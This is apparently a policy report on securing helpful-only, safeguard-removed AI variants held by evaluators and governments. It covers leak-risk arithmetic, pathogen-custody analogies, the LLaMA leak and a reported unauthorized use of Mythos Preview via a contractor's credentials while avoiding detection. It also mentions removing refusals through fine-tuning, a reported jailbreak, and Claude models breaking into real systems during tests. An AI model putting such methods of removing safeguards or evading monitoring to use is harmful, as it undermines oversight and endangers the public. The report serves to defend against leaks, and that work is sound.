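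The chain of custody needs some adjustment for elicited variants. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals is part of the tester's job, and the public will not use the result. The danger is that the altered model leaves the test, so the important questions are where the tester saves it and whether anyone registers it.

The matrix doesn't rate lasting access for someone who can read a model's internals, although in this report that includes reading the weights. An evaluator who keeps a copy of the weights has access that the developer can't revoke. The matrix partly covers this under theft, but a copy forgotten on a backup drive isn't theft, and nobody will look for it as they would for a stolen copy.

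The controls against lingering access are sensible and mostly cheap. Developers should make login details expire automatically, and contracts should state when access ends. Both sides should regularly check who still has access, look for dormant accounts, and follow a checklist when a test ends or a staff member leaves. However, there is little public evidence that lingering access has done harm. The report's example is a folder that an Anthropic contractor left open to anyone, with no sign that anybody misused it.

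These measures work well for accounts but badly for files. For files, the report recommends environments that block exports, logs of each session and contract terms that require the destruction of data. It doesn't recommend hashes, a register of copies or a record of which model each variant came from, so an evaluator could apply all its controls and still lose track of a fine-tuned variant. The matrix mentions behavioural fingerprinting (recognising a model from its answers) as a technique that attackers might use. A custodian might also use it to identify a stray copy whose hash has changed.

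The report covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers testing closed models, not government regulators or law enforcement. Its ratings weren't designed for bodies such as UK AISI or CAISI, which may hold more dangerous variants than a private evaluator and may be unable to show their records to outsiders.

The first recommendation in RUSI's summary of the report is that security concerns shouldn't stop safety-critical testing. This applies to custody rules in general, since a ledger that takes two days to fill in would use up much of a five-day test.

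### What AEF-1 asks of evaluators

Evaluators have also written a standard for themselves, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations, released it around the time of the forum's public launch. Version 1 is dated 4 December 2025.

Adan and colleagues describe AEF-1 as a set of conditions on access, resources, analytic autonomy and transparency of method. Evaluators should at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally should see its internals. They should have enough computing power and time, and should control the scope and methods of the evaluation and how its results are presented. These conditions protect the evaluator from interference by the developer. None of them requires anyone to register copies, record changes or confirm deletion, though the standard's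 detailed terms may go further than this summary.

The omission is understandable given the standard's purpose, but accurate custody records would also serve that purpose. SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1 and has adopted it, tests pre-release snapshots that are as close as possible to the version users will get. Developers often change a model between snapshot and release. If the developer supplied a signed hash of the snapshot, SecureBio could later show which version it had tested.

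Adding custody terms could also shut some evaluators out. Adan and colleagues, who studied African evaluation projects, point out that organisations with good infrastructure have written most of the minimum standards so far, including AEF-1. A small institute may not be able to pay for witnesses, audits and secure storage. It could avoid most of these costs by using an account on the developer's servers, but it would then depend on the developer for every test.

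### Lessons from transfers of dangerous pathogens

US law already requires a chain of custody for select agents, which are bacteria, viruses and other organisms that can multiply and could seriously threaten people, animals or plants. The same rules cover certain toxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run the programme.

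Only a registered laboratory may normally receive a select agent, and one of the agencies must approve each transfer beforehand. An approval lasts 30 days but becomes void immediately if any fact behind it changes. The recipient must report the package's arrival within two business days and must tell the agencies immediately if it is more than 48 hours late. These rules for human pathogens are in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, and its *§ 121.16 Transfers* sets the same deadlines for animal pathogens.

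One form covers the whole transfer. The recipient fills in the first part to request approval. The sender fills in the second part, which includes who packed the material, how many packages there are, when they ship and whom the sender notified, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS CDC Form 2 Guidance Document*. The recipient completes the third part after checking the contents. The program's *FAQ* explains that a package counts as received only when the intended recipient takes possession of it, so a signature at the loading dock is not enough.

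Much of this would suit model variants. If approvals lapsed when the facts changed, a tester who left the evaluator halfway through a project would lose approval. The pathogen rules also require advance approval to conduct certain risky experiments or possess their products. An equivalent rule for fine-tuning would have made B's unregistered models a breach from the moment they existed. A weakened strain of a select agent stays under the rules unless the programme has specifically excluded it, and compressed and retrained models should be treated the same way by default.

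The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* allows a laboratory to record 14 vials of tissue from one experiment under a single reference number, provided it can account for all 14. A developer can record the many files of a large model in the same way.

The comparison does not extend to inventory counts. The Federal Select Agent Program may require a laboratory to open a rarely used container, even one sealed with tamper-proof tape, so that inspectors can count the vials. A missing vial is evidence of a loss. Copying a model leaves the number of files unchanged, so even daily counts would not reveal it.

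Pathogens can cause a similar problem, because a dishonest worker could take a trace from a vial and grow more. The programme requires laboratories to record how much of a toxin is left after each use, but it doesn't require inventory records for organisms in an ongoing experiment. For those, it relies on locked rooms and vetted staff. Model custodians shouldn't copy that exemption, because weights are most exposed while a model is running. A copy in daily use needs closer tracking than one in storage.

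Speed is another difference. A one-terabyte model can cross a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about two and a quarter hours, so an alarm raised after 48 hours would come too late. The recipient should confirm receipt within minutes of the transfer, which software can do automatically.

A thief needs skill and equipment to keep a pathogen alive and grow it, while a stolen model can sit on a disk for years without care. Laboratories can destroy an organism with a tested method, check for survivors and sign a certificate. The certificate covers only the material they treated, so it can't rule out a hidden sample. A certificate for a deleted model has the same gap, and a hidden copy of a model is easier to make and keep.

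The pathogen rules also have legal force. Inspectors can arrive without notice and copy records, which laboratories must keep for three years. A laboratory must report a theft or loss immediately, even if it has already recovered the material. For frontier models, Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard on access for outside testers. How complete a variant's custody record is, and whether anyone checks it, depends largely on the agreement between the developer and the evaluator.

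## How risk changes as copies and holders multiply

Every new holder of a variant is another possible source of a leak, even if the custody record is perfect. The added risk depends on whether the developer sent out more copies of the weights, let more people use one hosted copy, or allowed testers to make new variants from the existing one.

### Copies, credentials and new variants

Suppose a developer has one helpful-only model. If it sends the weights to four evaluators, there are five copies, and a thief needs only one of them. If it keeps the weights and opens accounts for 50 testers, there is still only one copy to steal, but also 50 sets of login passwords or digital keys. If a tester then fine-tunes the model once for biology and once for hacking, there are three dangerous models instead of one.

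A developer can cancel a stolen credential, which leaves the thief with only the answers the model has already given. But the developer can't recall stolen weights, because the thief may have copied them to machines nobody else knows about.

In June 2026, Anthropic cancelled hosted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The US export-control order covered only foreign nationals. Developers can also cancel access for only some holders. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reported that the companies Dragos and Cisco kept an earlier version, Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access.

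Adding variants mainly changes what a thief can get. If an evaluator keeps three models on the same machine, one break-in can expose all three, so theft is about as likely as with one model. But the thief may get a version trained for hacking, not just one that doesn't refuse requests. Estimates of the chance of a leak should therefore count the holders, and estimates of the damage should also consider which variants each holder has.

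### The LLaMA leak

LLaMA, a Meta model with 65 billion weights, spread through BitTorrent in 2023. Meta decided case by case which researchers could download it, according to CyberScoop, but within days of the model's announcement someone had posted a download link on 4chan. A Meta spokesperson said the company shared such models with researchers to help evaluate them, a purpose close to that of external testing today.

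In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023), who led a US Senate subcommittee, wrote to Meta's chief executive about the leak. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, whether it had considered offering an API or a sandbox instead, and whether it had sent takedown notices. Taking down a public link doesn't remove the file from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

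Hurel and colleagues class the leak as accidental exposure, with no adversary involved. That may describe Meta's part, but whoever uploaded the model presumably meant to. Training can keep staff from misplacing files, but it won't stop an approved holder who wants to publish the weights.

The leaked LLaMA was the ordinary model Meta had given researchers, not an elicited variant, but it refused little. According to the US Senate letter, LLaMA wrote a message to trick a parent into sending money, which ChatGPT declined to write. In that respect, the leak resembled the loss of a helpful-only model, though one far less capable than those evaluators test now.

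### The Mythos Preview incident

In the second case, outsiders seem to have gained access to the model but not to its weights. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person.

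SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration. The group reportedly used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. It also reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that nobody would notice it. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also access other unreleased Anthropic models.

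Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It did not confirm the role of the contractor's employee or the claim about other models.

The investigation was still open when Jungco (2026) described it on 22 April in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings since, so there is no public account of how many people used the model or when their access ended.

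In June, Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this with the company. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the group had supposedly used a jailbreak that Amazon discovered, but the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Neither report connects this later claim with the contractor's account.

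Nobody has reported that the forum group copied the model's weights or used a variant made for elicitation. Anthropic could therefore end the group's access by closing the accounts it used, but only after identifying them. The group had reportedly been using the model for two weeks before the story appeared. Being able to cancel credentials helps much less if nobody is monitoring for unusual use, and monitoring is difficult when evaluators have asked the developer not to log their work.

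### The chance of at least one leak

If holder *i* has a probability pᵢ of leaking a variant within a year, it has a probability 1 − pᵢ of keeping it safe. If the holders' failures are independent, the chance that all of them keep it safe is the product of these numbers. The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

P(at least one leak) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The table assumes, purely for illustration, that every holder has a 2% chance of a leak each year. Hurel and colleagues note that public disclosure of incidents involving frontier models is limited, so there is little basis for a real estimate.

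| Holders | Chance of at least one leak if each keeps the variant for a year | If each keeps it for six weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 2.3% |

At these low rates, the total risk grows almost in proportion to the number of holders and the time they keep the variant. Six weeks is 6/52 of a year, so each holder's chance of keeping the variant safe rises from 0.98 to 0.98^(6/52), or about 0.9977. With five holders, deleting all the copies after six weeks reduces the risk more than letting only one holder keep the variant for a year.

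One weak holder can add more risk than several good ones. Suppose four evaluators each have a 1% chance of a leak and a fifth has a 15% chance. The chance of at least one leak is 18.3%, the same as for ten holders at 2% each. Removing the weak evaluator reduces it to 3.9%, while removing one of the others reduces it only to 17.5%. A developer that wants to limit risk should therefore consider who the holders are before considering how many there are.

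The formula also applies to credentials, where many more people can be involved. Mythos Preview began with a dozen launch partners, including Anthropic, and about 40 other organisations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 by June.

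David Lindner, head of information security at the software security company Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people probably had access to Anthropic's model Mythos even in April. "It was bound to happen," he said in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Lindner was guessing at the number, but if 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance a year of letting a credential escape, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With that many users, a developer should expect to lose some credentials and plan to catch the misuse early.

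The six-week figures are based on the assumption that risk builds up evenly over time. Risk may be highest at the start, when staff are moving files and setting up machines, and early deletion would then help less. Early deletion also helps less when one test follows another. Hurel and colleagues note that UK AISI assessed 30 models in the two years from 2023 to 2025. An institute that kept a variant of each for six weeks would have had nearly two in storage at any time, on average. Thieves would almost always have found at least one variant to steal, though fewer than if the institute had kept all 30.

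### Linked failures

Holders often depend on the same suppliers, so their failures are not fully independent. In August 2025, Google's security researchers reported that attackers had stolen login tokens from Drift, a chatbot made by Salesloft. The attackers used the tokens to take data from the sales databases that customers had connected to Drift. Hurel and colleagues cite this as an example of stolen credentials, but it also shows how one supplier's failure can expose many organisations at once.

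The Mythos Preview incident reportedly had a similar background. The forum group is said to have used information from an earlier breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models and handles data for several developers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces that breach to a compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source tool Mercor used. An evaluator with good security of its own could still have depended on Mercor or LiteLLM.

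Evaluators can also repeat one another's mistakes if they use the same test environments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models, running without their cyber safeguards, broke into real systems during tests. One evaluation partner had built all four tests. The models were supposed to be in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Nobody stole a model, but the incidents show that one partner's error can affect several tests.

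If each holder's own risk stays the same, such links lower the chance of at least one leak but raise the chance of several at once. Suppose again that five holders each have a 2% chance of a leak a year, but about half of that risk comes from a supplier they all use. The chance of at least one leak falls from 9.6% to about 5.9%, because more of the leaks happen together. The chance that all five leak in the same year rises from about three in a billion to about 1%.

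If five holders share a supplier, a breach there could expose all their copies at once. This may do little more harm than a single leak if the copies have the same weights, since the first leak already gives thieves the model. But if each holder has a different variant, all five variants could be lost together. A shared supplier can also raise the total risk by adding to each holder's existing risk instead of replacing part of it.

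However the failures are linked, the chance of at least one leak is between the riskiest holder's chance and the sum of all the holders' chances. For five holders with a 2% chance each, that range is 2% to 10%. Assuming the failures are independent gives 9.6%, which is close to the worst case, provided the 2% already includes attacks through suppliers.

### Chosen targets and the developer's own copy

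The formula treats each holder's risk as fixed, but attackers who want a particular variant will probably concentrate on the holder with the weakest security. A small institute that was safe enough while nobody had heard of it may become the main target once it receives a frontier model. A sixth holder with excellent security then adds little risk, while a careless one may add more than the formula gives. However, if attackers try the next holder after each failure, even holders with good security add to the total risk. Because attackers can choose their targets, a minimum security standard for every holder is more useful than a high average.

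Developers' systems can be breached, and some would argue that extra copies hardly matter because the developer's own copy is exposed anyway. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that outside researchers used an AI agent to get into some of Anthropic's internal systems. They reached sales, personnel and IT data, but Anthropic said they did not reach model weights.

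The argument that outside holders add little risk because the developer might lose the variant anyway works only if the developer is very likely to lose it. If the developer's own risk is p₀, outside holders add their combined risk multiplied by 1 − p₀. If the developer's risk is 2%, five outside holders at 2% each raise the total to 11.4%, an increase of 9.4 percentage points. If the developer's risk is 10%, the same five holders raise the total to 18.6%, an increase of 8.6 points.

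Someone who steals the developer's ordinary weights can often remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning, so a helpful-only copy may not give a thief much more than the ordinary model would. This reasoning doesn't apply to a variant that has gained new skills through long and expensive training. Even a helpful-only copy adds risk if the evaluator holding it is easier to steal from than the developer.

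### What fewer testers would miss

Using fewer testers also lowers the chance of finding a danger or an error, and the same formula applies. If, for example, each tester has a 30% chance of noticing a particular dangerous ability, the chance that at least one notices it is 66% with three testers and 83% with five.

A sixth tester would add five percentage points to the chance of finding the ability. If that tester held a copy for a year at a 2% risk, it would also add 1.8 points to the chance of a leak. Holding the copy for six weeks would add only 0.2 points. Whether the sixth tester is worthwhile also depends on how much harm a leak would do compared with a missed danger, and the two can differ greatly. A developer can't recall stolen weights but can withdraw a hosted model if someone later finds the danger, though perhaps only after it has hurt people.

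The benefit of extra testers also depends on how much they differ from one another. Five teams that use the same questions and prompts will tend to miss the same things. A biologist may add more to a group of hacking experts than another hacking expert would, even if the biologist is less skilled overall.

Hurel and colleagues argue that the speed and commercial pressure of AI development can leave developers with blind spots. They also cite a warning that overly strict access policies could centralise power and stifle research. The Anthropic incidents show how a developer can miss an error. The company disclosed three in July 2026 after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found the fourth in a set that the scan had missed.

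Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR did not discover the fourth incident, but Anthropic might have taken longer to find it if it had not been preparing for a review. That preparation required only transcripts of past tests and no additional copy of a model. Outsiders can therefore make some checks without putting the weights at further risk, though the transcripts may also need protection.

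### Shared variants, joint testing and shared results

A developer can keep most of the benefit of having several testers while limiting the number of copies. The simplest way is to host one variant and give every evaluator an account, so that five evaluators who would each have held a copy hold none. The evaluators' credentials can still leak, but the developer can cancel them.

Each evaluator could still fine-tune the shared variant briefly to check it for faults. If the add-ons stay on the developer's servers, this creates more variants but no new holders of the weights.

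The drawback is that one company or government can cut off everyone at once, as Anthropic's June shutdown showed. This matters more because states disagree about who may test a model. Evaluators could ask for a notice period in their contracts, but that wouldn't protect them from a government order.

In joint testing, several evaluators test one variant together in the same place. Suppose five evaluators would otherwise each keep a copy for six weeks. If each copy has a 2% chance of leaking per year, the chance of at least one leak is 1.2%. If one evaluator hosts a single copy for ten weeks and the others visit, the chance falls to about 0.4%. The host needs good enough security for the whole group, and the visitors need vetting, since any of them could use their access to steal the model.

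Joint testing works best if the teams write their questions and score the answers separately before they compare results. Otherwise, they may all adopt the same flawed method and lose the benefit of having several teams. Separate questions also let a government withhold secret material from its partners, though that material may still end up on the host's computers. Arranging all this takes time, which is a serious problem when testers have only a few days with a model. But five evaluators working at the same time need less of the developer's time than five who come one after another.

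Evaluators could go further and accept each other's results. If one institute tests a model for biological risks and another tests it for hacking, each can rely on the other's report in the field it did not test, so neither field requires a second copy or account. But an error in either report then affects both institutes. In the earlier illustration, at least one of two independent testers would find a dangerous ability 51% of the time, while an institute that relied on one other tester would learn of it only 30% of the time.

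The first institute can reduce this loss by sharing more than a score. The second institute needs to know which variant the first tested, how often that variant refused, what fine-tuning it had received and which tools it could use. With a sample of the transcripts, the second institute could also rescore some answers. Some transcripts will be too dangerous to send, so the second institute's staff may have to read them on the first institute's premises.

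Institutes should be quicker to accept evidence of danger than evidence of safety, since a variant may fail at a dangerous task only because the test was weak. If one institute has a record of a variant completing such a task, others can check the record without running the variant. If the variant failed and the developer plans to use that result to justify a release, a second team should repeat the test, preferably with a different method and on a hosted variant.

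## Governments as holders of variants without safeguards

If several evaluators share one copy of a variant, a government institute is an obvious choice to hold it. It can usually offer stronger physical security than a private tester. But it belongs to a state that may have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking and never refuses.

Governments have given this work to quite different bodies. UK AISI is a research organisation in a science ministry, and CAISI belongs to a US standards agency. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also gave a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government systems but also spies on foreign ones. Someone might reasonably trust a standards agency, but not an intelligence agency, with a helpful-only model.

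### The case for state custody

Governments investigate people before giving them a security clearance, and staff who leak secrets can go to prison. A private tester can check references and sue for breach of contract, but these are weaker protections. But while a clearance suggests that someone is unlikely to be a spy, it doesn't show that they will keep an accurate register of model files. If evaluators from six agencies take part in a test, more people could leak the variant than at a small firm, even if each is more reliable.

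Governments also know things about attackers that they can't share. An intelligence report on what a terrorist group has already tried may show which questions are worth asking a model, while a private tester would have to guess. This is a strong reason for governments to design and run some tests, but a weaker one for them to hold the weights, because an enclave could keep the questions secret from the developer. The weights have to move to a government machine mainly when the test must run on a classified network.

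Few evaluators could afford the guarded buildings and isolated networks that governments already own. If foreign intelligence services want to steal a variant, a government site may be the only place outside the developer with enough security to hold it. But government agencies have lost dangerous tools before. In 2017, attackers used a hacking tool that the NSA had reportedly developed to spread the WannaCry worm, which disrupted British hospitals.

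The state can also provide a secure building without doing the testing itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers for money. But because they depend on the Pentagon, they might be quicker to report a developer's mistakes than the Pentagon's misuse of a model.

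Public accountability is another advantage, at least in principle. Ministers answer to elected legislatures, and courts and auditors can examine what officials do, while a private tester answers mainly to its board and funders. But legislators can only ask about what they know, and the US government has kept its main rules for testing secret.

### The case against state custody

The most serious objection to government custody is that a state may want the capability for itself. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026. Two months later, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around that label and adopt Anthropic's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Trump's June order requires officials to test the hacking ability of advanced models and to help agencies, hospitals and utilities use such models for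 defence.

An agency might be tempted to keep a helpful-only variant after testing it, because the variant would do things that a commercial model refuses to do. Supporters of state testing can answer that a government doesn't need a test variant to get a capable model. It can buy an ordinary one, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, though Anthropic sold Claude Gov on terms that prohibited certain uses. There is no public evidence that any agency has kept a variant after a test.

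Secrecy would make such misuse hard to discover, and it can hide ordinary failures too. If an agency mislays a variant on a classified network, the loss may itself be classified, so other holders can't learn from it. The Federation of American Scientists criticises a similar weakness in how the US identifies dangerous models. The NSA director helps set the threshold and also decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) also notes that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, not a civilian body such as NIST.

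Some secrecy is unavoidable because publishing the test questions would help attackers, but inspectors with clearance could still check the custody records. Private testers also make serious mistakes, such as the configuration error that connected Claude models to real systems. UK AISI published an account of its own failure with Mythos 5. An institute that normally publishes its work is probably more likely to admit a failure than one that normally classifies its work, regardless of who funds them.

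A developer also has little power over a government that breaks its promises. With a private tester, it can write audit rights into the contract and sue for damages if the tester breaches it. But officials may refuse to let a company inspect a classified site, governments have some immunity from lawsuits, and Trump's order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

A company might never learn that an agency had misused a variant on a classified network, and so might not sue. Companies do sometimes sue governments and win, as Anthropic did in August, but that case was about a public blacklisting.

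A developer can also stop supplying models, but this is risky for a company that needs the government's goodwill. In August, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partners in their early-access programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

A civilian institute seems the better custodian when a test needs a classified network, as long as someone outside the institute can inspect its records. For most other tests, state custody adds little because the developer can keep the weights and let government and independent testers query the same variant.

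### What the US rules allow

CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let evaluators from across government take part in its tests. According to NIST, these evaluators regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes of national security experts from several agencies. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said that the older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memorandums of understanding.

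Interagency testing is useful because an expert on nerve agents can judge answers that a hacking specialist can't. But each agency also has its own mission, and someone who tests a model's hacking ability may then return to an office that breaks into foreign networks. Even without taking any files, that person knows what the model can do and how to get it to do it.

NIST's announcement, a short summary of the agreements, contains nothing about how long CAISI may keep a variant, whether other agencies may take copies, or whether officials may use a model for anything except testing. The agreements themselves may cover these points.

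Trump's June order goes a little further. Developers can choose to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before the models go to other trusted partners. Access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, "use" and nondisclosure. The word "use" is the closest the order comes to restricting what agencies do with a model. The 30-day limit applies to access, not deletion, and the order contains no rules for versions with reduced safeguards.

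The White House put the details in a framework that it completed in August and planned to show only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some useful custody controls, citing people briefed on the framework. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security storage, staff access would be limited, and detailed logs would show who had used them. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review.

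Officials reportedly also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, so the framework may be meant more for finished products than for helpful-only variants. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), so outsiders can't check whether it restricts later use.

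Two further measures in the autumn concerned companies' duties more than the government's. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that six companies signed a commitment in late September focused on internal controls and independent audits. In October, a presidential task force called the Super Intelligence Force began 120 days of work on AI policy. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that a defence official is building a system through which companies will warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks. If a variant leaked from a government computer, its developer would also need a warning from the government. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

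### Purpose limitation

Under purpose limitation, anyone who receives something for testing may use it only for testing. A similar rule in European data protection law stops organisations from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for.

The rule is hard to apply because a test can produce things that are useful outside the test. Suppose a helpful-only model finds an unknown flaw in a popular router during a test. Recording the flaw is part of the test. Telling the manufacturer goes beyond testing, but few people would object. If an agency keeps the flaw secret so that it can break into foreign networks, it has turned a safety test into a source of weapons, even if it never runs the model again. The rule therefore has to cover the answers, software flaws and attack methods that a test produces, as well as the model.

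The US government's stated reason for early access already goes beyond measuring risk. The White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received new models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This might only mean fixing flaws that the tests reveal, or it might mean running the models on government systems to look for more flaws. Both uses are defensive, but an agreement limited to testing would have to explicitly permit such a search.

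A workable agreement would list the permitted tests, the agencies taking part, the expiry date and the rules for outputs. Any other use would need the developer's written consent. If a government insisted on an emergency exception, a named minister should have to approve each use and tell an oversight body within days. Written terms can't stop undetected misuse, so they also need practical measures to back them up.

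| Method | How it limits use | What could get round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access through the developer's servers | Developer can close the account and may notice unusual activity | Misuse that looks like testing, or a promise not to keep logs |
| Closed test network | Model can reach only simulated targets | Staff who copy its methods and use them elsewhere |
| Enclave that accepts only an approved test program | Agency can't load the weights into other software | A broken enclave, or a program that allows too much |
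| Separate staff | Testers don't also work in hacking or surveillance units | Informal contact, or staff who change jobs |
| Cleared outside inspector | Inspector compares activity logs with the list of permitted tests | Activity that never enters the logs |

An enclave is probably the best technical protection on a government machine, though it works poorly for hacking tests. If an agency has an ordinary copy on a classified network, enforcement depends almost entirely on separate staff and inspection. The inspector should report to a legislature or court, because an agency that wants to use the model has little reason to investigate itself. The penalty for a breach could be an automatic halt to new variants until the inspector reports, so the developer would not have to accuse the government.

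### The dispute over British access

In autumn 2026, a public dispute began over which government tests models first. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards, to approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, and that similar US organisations had received the model. The institute had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

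On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked the companies not to share these models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Politico reported the request on 24 September and traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report the next day.

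A senior US official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had not stopped UK AISI from testing GPT-6 Astra before release. It's unclear whether the request explains the decision on Mythos 5.1, which came more than three weeks before the request became public. In its announcement, Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access, including to international partners.

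According to The Straits Times, the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that UK AISI would keep testing models before release. Asked whether this would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

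Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. But by 11 October, nearly six weeks had passed since Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) now has access to at least some models without safeguards. On 1 December, it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The models had to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and both Astra models succeeded. Their success shows why a state might want such a variant for itself. The report is not evidence that Anthropic has resumed sharing its newest models on similar terms.

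### What the European Union has received

The European Union's AI Office, which enforces EU rules for general-purpose AI, seems to have received less than UK AISI. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported in May that OpenAI was sharing GPT-5.5-Cyber with the office, businesses and governments. Quartz described this as a limited preview for vetted cybersecurity teams, so it was probably a restricted product rather than a variant made for capability tests.

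On 11 May, a European Commission spokesperson said it was not yet clear whether the AI Office, the Commission's digital department or the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA would receive the access to GPT-5.5 that OpenAI intended to give, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). When Politico asked how the Commission would stop the access from falling into the wrong hands, the spokesperson promised precautions but gave no details, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported.

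Anthropic gave ENISA access instead. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the agency would join Project Glasswing, the early-access programme for Mythos. By September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

The Commission said it would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. There is no public confirmation that the office has used those powers to do so, or that any developer has given it a helpful-only model.

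### Voluntary agreements across borders

A voluntary agreement between a British institute and an American company doesn't bind the US government. The government needed a formal order in June to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models, but in September a request was apparently enough to keep new models from UK AISI. The US official's reason was that American agencies should go first, not that the British had handled models badly, so even perfect custody records might not have protected the institute's access.

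Such interruptions may also encourage worse custody, because a tester that expects to lose access has a reason to ask for its own copy of the weights, keep it longer than necessary and save more of the model's answers. A copy in London would keep working if the US government objected, but it would also give thieves another target. It would soon be out of date, and the institute would still need the developer's cooperation to get the next model.

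Britain could pass a law requiring developers to submit their models. This would strengthen its position with companies that sell there, but it would not bind the US government, and a company facing conflicting demands might delay its British release. A written agreement between the two governments would be more useful. It could set the order of testing and a maximum delay, and specify what happens to tests already under way and who must confirm deletion if access ends early. Either government could still withdraw, but it would have to give notice.

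The secret US framework makes this harder to plan. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners, and Conner still listed sharing with them as an open question two months later. UK AISI should therefore assume that it could lose access during any test and run the most important experiments first. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want it to do more work that doesn't depend on early access, such as developing Inspect, its open-source testing software, which other national institutes already use.

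## The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute

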